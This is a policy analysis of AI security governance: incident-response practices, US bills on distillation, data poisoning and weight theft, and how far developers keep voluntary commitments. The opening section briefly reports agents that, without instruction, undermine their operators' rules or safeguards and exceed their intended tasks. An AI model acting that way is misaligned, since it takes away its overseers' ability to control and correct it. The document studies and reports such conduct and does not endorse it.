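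### The October 2026 practices on AI incidents

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The practices concern agents that, without instruction, act in ways that undermine their operators' rules or safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, developed the document with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST presented the document as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about incident response.

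The public work began with a NIST workshop in May 2026, ten months after the Action Plan. MeriTalk reported that more than 400 people took part, from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society. NIST's invitees included AI developers, service providers, incident responders, infrastructure operators and security professionals.

The speakers included people whose companies would have to apply any resulting guidance. One was Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents (NIST, 2026). He argued that each phase of the traditional response plan needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Another presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), covered how the Frontier Model Forum's members share information with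 one another.

NIST later announced that it would update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, much as Saul had suggested. Amazon may not have shaped the decision, since the Action Plan had already called for adding AI incidents to existing guidance, and this kind of overlap makes influence hard to measure. Saul has handled a great many incidents, which makes him a good adviser, but he also works for Amazon, which sells the computing services NIST would be writing about.

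The process became narrower after the May workshop. Members of Task Group 8, which NIST planned as a body to discuss incident response, gave feedback on the practices before release. MeriTalk described the group as a forum for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's account of the drafting mentions this feedback and the workshop, but no public comment period. NIST also planned a document on agents that exceed their intended tasks.

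The task group may have had only a few weeks. The centre took the name CAISSI in 2026, and MeriTalk's report on NIST's plans, which already used that name, described both the group and the document as still to come. The whole process took about five months from workshop to publication. The ordinary route can be slow. For IR 8596, NIST planned another draft after the first round of comments and would then have to consider comments on that draft too.

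Speed mattered because developers were already training and testing such agents, and advice that arrived in 2028 would be of little use to them. Few people outside these companies have watched a capable agent get around its restrictions, so a draft written without the companies' help might have contained instructions that nobody could carry out. CAISSI also had its own experience of testing advanced models securely, which is important for its independence because an agency that has done the work can tell when a company is exaggerating how difficult a safeguard would be.

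But the members' interests differ from the public's on some of the practices, most obviously on when to notify the government. A developer that reports an incident early risks bad publicity and an investigation, so it would prefer to report fewer incidents, later and in less detail. The task group may have argued for that, or it may have asked for clearer and stricter wording so that competitors would have to report too. Readers can't tell which without seeing the draft the group received and the feedback it gave.

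Because the practices are voluntary, a developer can ignore an instruction that doesn't work, so a drafting mistake does less harm. It can still matter, because lawyers expect regulators and courts to use NIST's nonbinding texts as a measure of reasonable care, and a hurriedly written sentence could become evidence in a lawsuit.

NIST could keep most of the speed and regain much of the scrutiny by inviting comments after it releases the guidance. Developers could use the guidance immediately, and outsiders would have, say, 60 days to point out errors before NIST revised it. This would also bring in people missing from the task group, such as the operators of outside systems that an agent might damage. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST expects further phases of the work, so it could still do this.

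### Bills that would request more guidance

The earliest of the main bills, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". Representative Darin LaHood announced the House version in June 2025, according to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate companion. The playbook would include measures to protect model weights and counter insider threats, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*. The NSA would have to consult prominent AI developers and researchers, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit facilities.

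The NSA could learn things from site visits that a company would not put in a written comment, such as where employees actually keep their copies of a model. The NSA would also have to identify any level of security that needs substantial government involvement. RAND and the SL5 drafters have concluded that the highest levels probably do.

LaHood cited DeepSeek's alleged distillation of American models as one reason for the bill. But the measures in these two accounts mostly address break-ins, insiders and espionage, and would do little to stop a customer from saving a model's answers.

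The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has a much wider scope. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It covers all three threats in separate provisions. Section 102 would write NIST's AI centre into law and have it develop voluntary guidance on attacks including model extraction. A later clause in that section adds data poisoning. Section 321 would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on whether existing protections for model weights are sufficient, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

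Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also make some duties compulsory, mainly those concerning weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights. Developers would also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, a category that includes unauthorised access to weights, changes to them and their exfiltration. Trahan's office gives the maximum fine as $1 million per day, which is heavier than the $1 million per violation reported by the Washington Examiner. The draft has no equivalent category for a distillation campaign or a poisoned dataset.

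This difference is defensible because a company can usually tell whether a known transfer of its weights was authorised, but may never be certain that a customer was distilling its model or that a strange document was meant to poison its training data. A legal duty to report suspected distillation could produce thousands of reports about honest customers.

Congressional drafters also borrow from one another. The data poisoning clause in the House draft matches one in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) almost word for word. That bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in February. The July 2026 Senate bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability comes closest to covering all three threats, if "extraction" includes copying a model's behaviour.

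The AI Cyber Defense Act is the narrowest of these bills. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October 2026. Under the bill, NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It would also set up a roundtable on the use of AI for cyber defence.

MeriTalk points out that the bill sets no deadline for NIST to develop the standards. NIST would have to begin talking to companies within 180 days of the bill becoming law and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but it could talk to companies for years without missing a deadline.

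MeriTalk and *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (The Korea Times, 2026) list the same countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. According to MeriTalk, companies cannot take part in the drafting if they or their parent companies are headquartered in those countries. This would exclude DeepSeek and an American subsidiary of Alibaba.

The table also includes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would mainly punish distillers but also require the government to publish best practices.

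| Bill | Distillation | Data poisoning | Weight theft | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Cited as a reason for the bill | None reported | NSA playbook | Introduced in both chambers |
| Great American AI Act | Voluntary guidance on model extraction | Voluntary guidance | Compulsory frameworks and incident reports; an audit of existing protections | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
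| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Best practices, a public list of attackers, possible sanctions | None reported | None reported | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, April 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Official definition and voluntary standards | None reported | None reported | Referred to House Science Committee, October 2026 |

Sponsors must reintroduce any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The AI Cyber Defense Act was introduced only about ten weeks before then. In December, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) covered a panel where speakers from OpenAI, Comcast and other organisations were already discussing what the next Congress should do. Just Security reported that Congress might add the model theft bill to the annual defence bill, which would give it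 another route to passage.

Antitrust law complicates any effort by competitors to write guidance together. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information about distillation, but uncertainty about antitrust rules limits this sharing, according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Just Security argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of information such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks. Company lawyers would still have to assess each case, and cautious ones tend to advise against sharing.

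Antitrust concerns about sharing security information have been addressed before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress made that position law. The Great American AI Act would extend the 2015 law until 2035. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026) describes a separate proposal from July 2026 that would create an "affirmative defense" for AI developers who cooperate in good faith against threats such as theft and distillation. Someone could still sue them, but they could defeat the claim by proving that they cooperated solely on a security risk that the law covers.

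Such a defence would help companies share information about an attack. It could also protect an agreement to bar a troublesome rival from all their services, if they could present the rival as a distiller. How easily companies could misuse the defence therefore depends on the definition of "distillation".

### What counts as a distillation attack

Developers and the government want a definition broad enough to cover campaigns that change form quickly. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut that lead to four to six months. His figures show how much the companies think is at stake, but they don't separate the effect of distillation from that of rivals' own research.

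OpenAI has asked the US government to work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes this request with approval. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests exploring a "Distillation Defense Framework" led by NIST. Official guidance would help a provider justify closing a suspicious account, because the provider could cite a published standard as well as its own judgement.

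The model theft bill in the U.S. Congress treats training that follows a provider's terms of service as a legitimate research method, "fundamentally distinct" from an extraction attack. This rule is easy to apply, but it lets each provider decide what is legitimate. If a company changed its terms to forbid all training on its models' answers, a project that had counted as legitimate research would no longer qualify.

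The bill limits this danger by aiming its sanctions at foreign "entities of concern", but a voluntary standard might have no such limit. A provider could apply the same definition to a student in Ohio as to a laboratory in Hangzhou, with far less evidence than a sanctions case would need.

Advocates of open research and open models worry about this kind of overreach. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking, or stop American developers from using distillation while foreign ones continue to use it. It wants a narrower definition of the forbidden conduct, stronger standards of evidence and protection for legitimate research. Nathan Lambert has a similar aim in proposing to call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", which would keep "distillation" as the name of a normal technique.

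Many American firms have built products on Chinese models whose weights are free to download, and Just Security acknowledges that sanctions on the Chinese developers would raise hard questions for these firms. A start-up that adapts a Qwen model cannot know how much of the model's ability came from Claude. If the definition covered anyone who benefits from distilled abilities, the start-up could be penalized for something Alibaba did.

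Other critics point out that the developers trained their own models on books, articles and code without asking most of the authors, some of whom have sued. This doesn't entitle a rival to deceive the developers with fraudulent accounts, but it is a better argument against the idea that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself. A developer that claims the right to train on any text it can lawfully read will struggle to explain, except by pointing to the contract, why a paying customer may not train on the answers it has bought.

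These arguments suggest three possible tests for an attack: whether someone broke the provider's terms, whether they obtained access by deception, and whether they copied the model's abilities. The table applies each test to four invented cases.

| Case | Broke the terms | Deceptive access | Copied abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a rival model through thousands of fraudulent accounts | Attack | Attack | Attack |
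| A university, using its own name, trains a small model on 8,000 answers although the terms forbid it | Attack | No attack | Attack |
| A laboratory runs a benchmark, as the terms allow, and publishes the answers | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| A start-up that never had an account trains on those published answers | No attack | No attack | Attack |

The best test for security guidance is whether the distiller deceived the provider. This test covers the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies described and leaves the university's breach to contract law, under which the provider can close the account or sue. The complaint about the developers' own training data doesn't undermine it, since the test doesn't depend on who owns the knowledge in an answer. Its weakness is that a large competitor could distil under its real name until the provider noticed, but a provider can deal with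 a known customer much more easily than with 25,000 false identities.

In June 2026, a provider's use of a private definition led to a dispute with its users. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised after users learned that its Claude Fable 5 model had been silently giving limited answers to people suspected of trying to replicate its technology. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Public comment on a draft would have let Anthropic's customers explain why they had objected in June, but it would also have shown distillers what to expect, so the agencies had some reason to avoid it.

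The definition doesn't need such secrecy, because it can describe the forbidden conduct without saying how providers detect it. Yet the AI Cyber Defense Act, as MeriTalk describes it, would have NIST work on the definition with businesses that develop, sell or deploy AI, or that supply computing power, data or technical services for it. Universities and open-source volunteers don't obviously belong to that group, although a broad definition would affect them most. NIST could still publish a draft for public comment. If it asked commenters to classify a dozen cases like those in the table, it would quickly learn where the wording was too broad.

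## Whether developers adopt voluntary practices

Most large AI developers have signed voluntary security commitments, but there is much less evidence that they keep them, especially the promises to protect model weights. The main studies score companies from public documents, so they measure disclosures about security better than security itself. They barely cover data poisoning or distillation.

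### What counts as adoption

"Adoption" can mean that a company has signed a commitment, published a policy on how it will meet that commitment, put the controls in place, or had an independent party check that the controls work. A company that has done one of these may not have done the others.

Anyone can quickly confirm that a company has signed a commitment to guard against dishonest employees, and can read the company's policy. But outsiders can't see whether the company screens the engineers who handle its model weights. They also can't tell whether someone with an engineer's login could copy the weights, unless the company has this tested and publishes the result.

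Developers do not always follow their published commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In one of the eight, the companies promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. None of the eight deals specifically with data poisoning or distillation.

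In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

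The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had published evidence of a secure environment for weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had published evidence of access limits, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

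The paper also gives the average as 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the detailed score tables but none in the text. Weight security ranks last with either average.

If Palantir's score is zero, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned all eight points, 44% of those available to them, and the other ten companies earned none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those ten mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them. The 17% average therefore understates how well the leading developers did, but 44% is still a poor result for a promise that all six had made 17 months earlier.

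The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Half the companies received most of these points automatically because they didn't make models that produce audio or images. The other half averaged 84%, still far higher than any company's score for securing model weights except Palantir's, which is disputed.

Forum members also scored higher across all eight commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. Membership may not be the cause, since the members include some of the largest companies, which have the most staff to write public documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. They have no scores from before 2023, so they can't tell whether signing changed what any company did.

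The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies strongest on marking AI-generated content and weakest on weight security. This is almost certainly the same study, so the report's summary shouldn't count as additional evidence.

### What public documents miss

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Suppose eight of the 16 companies ran good insider-threat programmes but only one mentioned its programme publicly. Wang and colleagues would have recorded one programme, just as they would if only one existed.

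Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish details of how they detect dishonest employees, because those details would help such employees avoid detection. But secrecy can't explain all the low scores. The commitments also include paying outsiders who report flaws in AI systems. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company with no public evidence of one probably didn't have one. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%.

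Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI and Microsoft earned points for saying that they had secure research environments and controlled access to them, but the study did not test those environments. Companies can also judge their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies partly by releasing material about its models to the public.

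Each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could disclose more without weakening their security. For example, a company could confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining what triggers an investigation.

### Scores for safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Six other companies, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI), had promised a framework but hadn't published one. The September 2026 advisory accuses MiniMax and Zhipu of distillation attacks.

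The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean a company is reckless. Scores for measures against theft varied more than scores for any other kind of safeguard. The table compares some of these scores with the points for weight security in the White House study.

| Company | Points for weight security, Wang and colleagues | Measures against theft in its framework, Stelling and colleagues |
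|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 of 3 | 74% |
| Microsoft | 2 of 3 | 49% |
| Anthropic | 2 of 3 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2 of 3 | 40% |
| Meta | 0 of 3 | 10% |
| xAI | Not included | 0% |

Amazon ranks in the middle in the first study and at the top in the second. It devotes nearly three pages of its framework to security and names the encryption standards it uses, while xAI writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The second study rewards detailed writing, so Amazon's top rank doesn't show whether it protects its weights better than Anthropic does.

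Developers also tend to give less detail about security for more dangerous models, where detail is most needed. Anthropic described its measures for less dangerous models in detail, but gave only general outcomes for the next level up. OpenAI did the same with its two highest capability levels. These scores are for a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

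Third-party verification of security measures was rare. The highest score for it was 25%, which only Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks reached. Anthropic planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required them for one capability level but gave no details for the most dangerous level.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey responses from five of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

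These grades, including Anthropic's C+, are of little use for judging security against the three threats, because none of the 37 indicators specifically covers weight protection, poisoned training data or distillation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it.

### Promises that changed

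Companies can also change their voluntary promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the expert panel called this "moving the goalposts".

This affects security because a pause is the main consequence a framework can attach to inadequate protection. For example, a framework might require defences against professional thieves for any model able to help build weapons. If the model is ready before the defences are, a company with a firm pledge to pause has to stop until they are in place, while a company without one can continue and promise to add the defences later.

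Some of the companies tied their new positions to what competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored already contained a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer built equally dangerous models without equivalent ones, on the grounds that lowering them would add little to the total risk. This reasoning may hold for one company acting alone, but if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

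A company may have a good reason to revise its framework, such as learning that a measure doesn't work. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log explaining each change, so that outsiders can tell an improvement from a weaker promise. xAI's 2025 framework shows why such a log would help. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, left them out. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

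### Sharing information about distillation

Distillation campaigns spread across providers, so developers need to warn one another about them. All 16 companies in the White House study belonged to an information-sharing forum, a consortium run by NIST's AI centre. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, usually the Frontier Model Forum. Nine had shared non-public information with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal arrangements to share it with the government.

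These figures predate the distillation disclosures of February 2026. Forum members share some information about distillation, but membership is a poor measure of how well that sharing works. A member could wait a month before reporting a network of fraudulent accounts, and by then the distiller would have moved on. The Forum could publish the number of networks its members reported each year and the typical delay in reporting them, without naming any customer.

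### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
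2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments because it provides for outside verification. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January as well.

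The audits may still be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. One company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that spends months trying to defeat its controls, and another could meet it by hiring a firm that reads its policies and interviews its managers. Accounts of the accord also don't mention any duty to publish the auditors' findings.

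A more basic limit of the accord as a security measure is that its controls, as reported, concern what models might do, such as hacking into other systems or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They don't include protecting the weights from theft, checking training data for poison or detecting distillation. An auditor could therefore approve everything in the accord without asking how many copies of the weights exist. Some controls would still help, since a system that stops a model from reaching the internet may also stop a thief from sending weights out.

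The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, so they could add these subjects later, but the accord doesn't require them to. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the accord was announced.

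### How voluntary texts become binding

A text that no law enforces can still bind a company through its customers, its insurers or the courts.

Government purchasing is the most direct route to adoption, and it already imposes NIST's general security controls on federal contractors. It has the most influence on companies that depend on government sales and little on developers that sell mainly to consumers. Congress can also use purchasing rules against distillers. MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. If it passed, a Chinese model built on copied answers would be worth less in the American market, but the bill would apply equally to Chinese models whose developers had distilled nothing.

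Private contracts work in a similar way. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to follow the ETSI standard and can sue if it doesn't. The bank will probably care most about its own data and the model's reliability, so it has good reason to ask for protection against poisoning but less reason to pay extra to stop the developer's rivals from distilling the model.

An insurer can ask about security before covering a developer, and charge more or refuse if the answers are poor. A developer that answers falsely may lose its cover. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and few thefts of weights are publicly known. They would also struggle to price cover for a theft that led to a disaster, because the damage could exceed any policy limit.

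In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Published guidance mainly helps them show a failure to take reasonable care. If NIST, RAND and most competitors recommend two-person approval for copying weights, a company without it will find it harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable. Causation is more difficult to prove. If a thief steals a model and someone else uses it in an attack, the victim has to connect the attack to that model and persuade the court to hold the developer responsible for other people's crimes.

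A developer's own statements can be easier to enforce, because American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. A company that advertises security measures it doesn't have risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. This risk also gives companies a reason to say less about their security.

### Security duties in European and state law

The EU AI Act directly requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so.

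Under the code, companies should also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and criminals without state backing. The British code on AI security has no such statement. The Act's own rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, mention data poisoning but don't yet apply.

In the United States, the main duties come from three state laws, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the proposed Great American AI Act. All three laws require large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the cybersecurity of their model weights.

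| State law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois bill, which also requires independent audits, was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. By July, the Future of Life Institute listed it among state laws in force or due to take effect.

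The reporting duties may not apply when a developer discovers the theft of its weights before anyone has misused them, although that is when a warning would be most useful. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The Great American AI Act draft would close this gap by dropping that requirement. But it would also suspend for three years the state laws that specifically regulate model development, probably including most of these three.

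Companies that must publish a framework still choose their own level of security. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines make voluntary promises enforceable, but they may also discourage precise ones. When a company names its encryption standard, as Amazon does, a prosecutor can check compliance much more easily than when it promises only "appropriate" security. A minimum standard in the law would remove much of the advantage of vague wording, because it would apply regardless of what a company's framework said.

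As the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, none of the state laws requires developers to defend against distillation or data poisoning.

### Voluntary or compulsory

Voluntary practices have a mixed record on speed, which their supporters cite as an advantage over legislation. The companies that signed the September accord had their first deadline three months later, and Congress could hardly have acted that quickly. But more than a year after signing the 2023 commitments, most signatories had published nothing about how they protected weights.

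A second argument for voluntary measures is their flexibility. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different approaches and use one approach across several countries. If this worked well, good practices should spread as companies learned from one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies, then, haven't copied the best practices of others. They may not have had time, since many of the frameworks were new when the researchers scored them.

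Developers also have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but this doesn't show that compliance should be voluntary. Security auditors can examine those details in confidence, as tax inspectors do with a company's accounts. The Great American AI Act draft would give licensed auditors access to unredacted documents while letting developers protect their trade secrets.

The government's limited expertise is a better reason for caution. A law that required a particular filter for poisoned data would probably be out of date before it took effect, and the filter might never have worked. How much expertise the government lacks depends on the threat. Developers know far more than officials about suspicious traffic on their own services, but the NSA probably knows more than any developer about how foreign intelligence services steal files. Representative Josh Gottheimer similarly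 argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of dangerous capabilities.

The case for making security practices mandatory is that weak security can also harm people other than the developer. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer loses some business, but the hospital and its patients bear the worst of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection. The argument is weaker for distillation, because the developer loses much of its lead and so already has a strong reason to prevent it, but copied models without safeguards can still hurt other people.

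Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model for six months to improve its security may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) argued that without a common legal minimum, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards. The weakened pause pledges support this argument, particularly where companies cited competitors' behaviour as a reason.

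The third argument, that outsiders can't verify voluntary claims, has the strongest support. None of the studies described here could establish how well any company protects its weights, so they can't prove that voluntary practice has failed. They do show that the public has no reliable way to tell whether it has succeeded.

The short record of legal requirements isn't especially encouraging. Mistral, which is based in the European Union, came last in the 2026 index despite the EU's strict rules, though this is weak evidence against the rules because the index covers much more than they do. The Future of Life Institute also found that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. The laws seem to have led to more disclosure,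 but their effect on security is still unknown.

Two current proposals would make more of the system compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The June 2026 executive order only invites developers to share models early.

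The deadline is a sensible answer to worries about slow officials, since the government bears the consequences of its own delay. But the review would examine what a malicious actor could do with a model, and as MeriTalk describes it, the bill wouldn't require any test of how easily such an actor could get the model. A developer could pass the review with its weights on a poorly protected server. The NSA's access would also create another route to the model that someone has to secure.

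Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 is broader but less developed, since it is an outline, not a bill. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before release. Developers would also have to disclose material security risks and report serious incidents. The standards could cover weight theft and data poisoning if NIST included them, but the risks Cantwell lists mostly concern what models might do.

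The adoption record supports a narrower obligation than either proposal. For the most dangerous models, the law could require an outside team to try to steal the weights every year and the developer to give the results to a regulator in confidence. It could also require developers to report any theft within days, even if no one had yet been harmed. Developers could still choose their defences, and the details would stay secret. The main difficulty would be finding enough skilled testers whom both the companies and the government trust.

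The case for a similar duty on distillation is weaker, because developers' detectors might wrongly flag many honest customers. For data poisoning, a reasonable first step would be to require developers to record where their training data came from, since an auditor can check those records without deciding whether the data has been poisoned.
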